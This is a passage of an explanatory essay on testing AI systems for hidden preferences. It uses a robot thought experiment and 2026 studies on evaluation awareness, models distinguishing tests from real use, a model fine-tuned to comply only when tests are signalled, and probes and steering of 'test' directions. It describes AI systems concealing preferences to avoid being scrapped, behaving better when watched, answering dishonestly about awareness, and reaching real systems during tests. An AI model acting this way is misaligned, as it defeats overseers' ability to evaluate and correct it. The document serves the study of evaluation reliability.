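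As with the disconnected switch, a simulated opportunity can reveal a preference if the agent believes that it is real. Suppose a robot with R₁₀₀ thinks there is a probability p that the open door is a test. In a test there is no yard behind the door, so driving through it is worth 0. If the robot expects no other consequences, it drives through whenever

100(1 − p) > 1,

which is true for any p below 99%. Even a robot that is almost sure the door is fake will try it, because the yard is worth so much more than the shelf.

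Now suppose the robot expects the trainers to scrap any robot that fails a test. If it passes, it will later get a real chance to enter the yard, which is worth 90 to it now. If the door is real, this is its only chance. It then drives through only if

100(1 − p) > 1 + 90p,

or p below about 52%. At p = 60%, the robot that expects no consequences reveals its preference, while the robot that fears the scrapyard drives to A, just as a robot with R₀ would.

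The trainers may also misjudge a robot that does drive through. A robot that would never hit a real visitor might drive through a picture of one because it knows nobody will get hurt.

Developers may also be wrong about what they have prevented a model from reaching. In July 2026, the Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that some of its models had reached real systems at three organisations during tests.

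### When an AI can recognise a test

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats the testing of language models as a problem of identifiability. Its main theorem assumes that the evaluator sees only a finite set of interactions, that the AI may respond to signs that it is in a test, and that at least two hypotheses about the AI predict the same behaviour in all those interactions but different behaviour elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test based on those interactions can distinguish between these hypotheses.

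The third assumption comes close to stating the conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional rather than universal. It is harder to establish whether the assumption holds for a particular AI. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt explicitly signals an evaluation and to behave differently when equivalent prompts lack the signal. This shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce a model for which the assumption holds, but not that models become like this when nobody intends it.

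A second result is more informative because it limits how much an AI's behaviour can change between tests and real use. Let I be the amount of information, in natural units, that the AI's observations carry about which of the two it is in, with both equally likely. Then for any action,

difference in probability ≤ √(2I).

If an AI's observations carry no information about whether it is in a test or in real use, it must behave the same way in both. If it has one clue that is right 80% of the time, the clue carries about 0.19 nats of information, so the probability of an action can differ between tests and real use by at most 62 percentage points. An AI that misbehaves exactly when the clue points to real use will misbehave in 80% of real cases and 20% of tests, a difference of 60 points.

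Such an AI has an 11% chance of passing ten tests in a row if the clue varies independently between tests. If every test shares the same clue, the chance of passing them all is 80%, however many tests the developers run. It is therefore better to vary the features that might give a test away than to repeat one scenario.

The bound also applies to robots that do not suspect they are being tested. If the door is shut in every test and open in every real case, its position is enough to distinguish the two. I is then about 0.69 and the bound exceeds 1, so the bound allows any difference in behaviour.

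Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, choosing the questions that worked best for that model, and averaged the answers into a score. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one (AUROC). Guessing would give 0.5, and the models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

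The clue that is right 80% of the time would score 0.8 on this measure, so these models can detect tests well enough that they could behave very differently when tested. But Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. They also assume that the models answer honestly, which they acknowledge nobody has tested. A model could give wrong answers on purpose to look unaware.

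Some models say, unprompted, that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model said this so often.

### Asking the robot what it wants

Developers can also ask a model about its preferences, but, as with the robot's loudspeaker, this tests its answers.

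Friedl and colleagues' argument suggests why correct answers in training don't show that the robot will report its preferences accurately elsewhere. Their theorem concerns questions about the environment, but a similar problem arises when trainers ask the robot about itself. If they ask whether it prefers A to B, they can check its answer by watching it drive. If it answers 100 such questions correctly, it may have learned to report its values, or to repeat what the trainers' driving records show. These two policies give the same answers about every shelf, but they can give different answers about the yard, for which there are no records.

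The 100 correct answers are still useful, because they rule out a robot that answers at random or always denies wanting anything. They would be more useful if the trainers asked some of the questions before they knew the answers, then built the new shelves and checked. That would also rule out a robot that only repeated records, but not one that reported its values truthfully except when the truth would alarm the trainers.

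### Looking inside the network

An investigator who could read the robot's preferences from its network would not need to open the door. A robot with R₁₀₀ may have an internal state that a robot with R₀ lacks. To use such a state as evidence, the investigator would have to establish its link to choice:

1. Find a pattern of activity in the network that tracks how the robot values the shelves it can reach.
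2. Change the pattern artificially and check that the robot changes its route accordingly.
3. Read the robot's value for the yard while the door is shut.
4. Open the door for a few copies of the robot, somewhere safe, and compare their choices with the prediction.

Without the second step, the pattern might reflect something that only correlates with value, such as how often the robot has visited a shelf. Without the fourth step, the investigator has to assume that a link established for shelves also holds for a place the robot has never entered.

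Researchers studying evaluation awareness have tried the first two steps for a model's belief that it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues studied six language models with public weights. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt said the model was talking to a real user, and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. They took the average difference in internal activity between the two as the direction that represents a test. At the best layer of each model, this direction separated real conversations from standard test questions with an AUROC above 0.7.

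A judge found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions. The internal measure barely predicted which answers would contain such a sign, with a correlation below 0.19 at every layer. An investigator who relied on the models' answers would therefore miss a distinction present in their networks.

Pushing a network's activity towards the "test" side raised the judge's average score for awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model, on a scale from 0 to 3. So the direction can influence what a model says, even though its ordinary variation explains little of it. A pattern that has an effect when pushed hard may play only a small part in the model's normal decisions. Very strong pushes also made some models return empty answers, so a change in behaviour can be a sign of damage.

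*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which explicit reasoning about being tested could reduce covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. The paper treats this as a problem for measurement.

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, it examined the model's internal activity. According to a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the company's safety report, suppressing the model's representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, but had limited effects on other tests.

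Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested, and so be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Or wondering about tests may be part of how it recognises misuse, and it would do the same with real users. The commentary suggests that it should not be hard to find out which is right. One way would be to suppress the same representations while the model responds to copies of real misuse attempts that it normally takes to be genuine. If it became more cooperative there too, the suppression would be interfering with its ability to recognise misuse, and the first explanation would lose much of its support.

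These experiments concern what a model believes about its situation. Preferences are harder to study because a network may not store a separate value for each outcome. Santos-Grueiro also considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects a lasting commitment rather than a superficial rule.

Investigators could practise on robots whose preferences they know. One team could train 50 robots to seek the yard and 50 to ignore it, all with the door open, and then shut the door. A second team would have to sort the robots without opening the door. Friedl and colleagues propose similar exercises with models that have hidden knowledge. If the second team sorted 95 of the 100 robots correctly, its method would have detected a difference that could not be found in records of the robots driving with the door shut. But these robots would have learned about the yard from experience.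 The method might still fail on a robot that had never been there and valued the yard only because it liked parcels.
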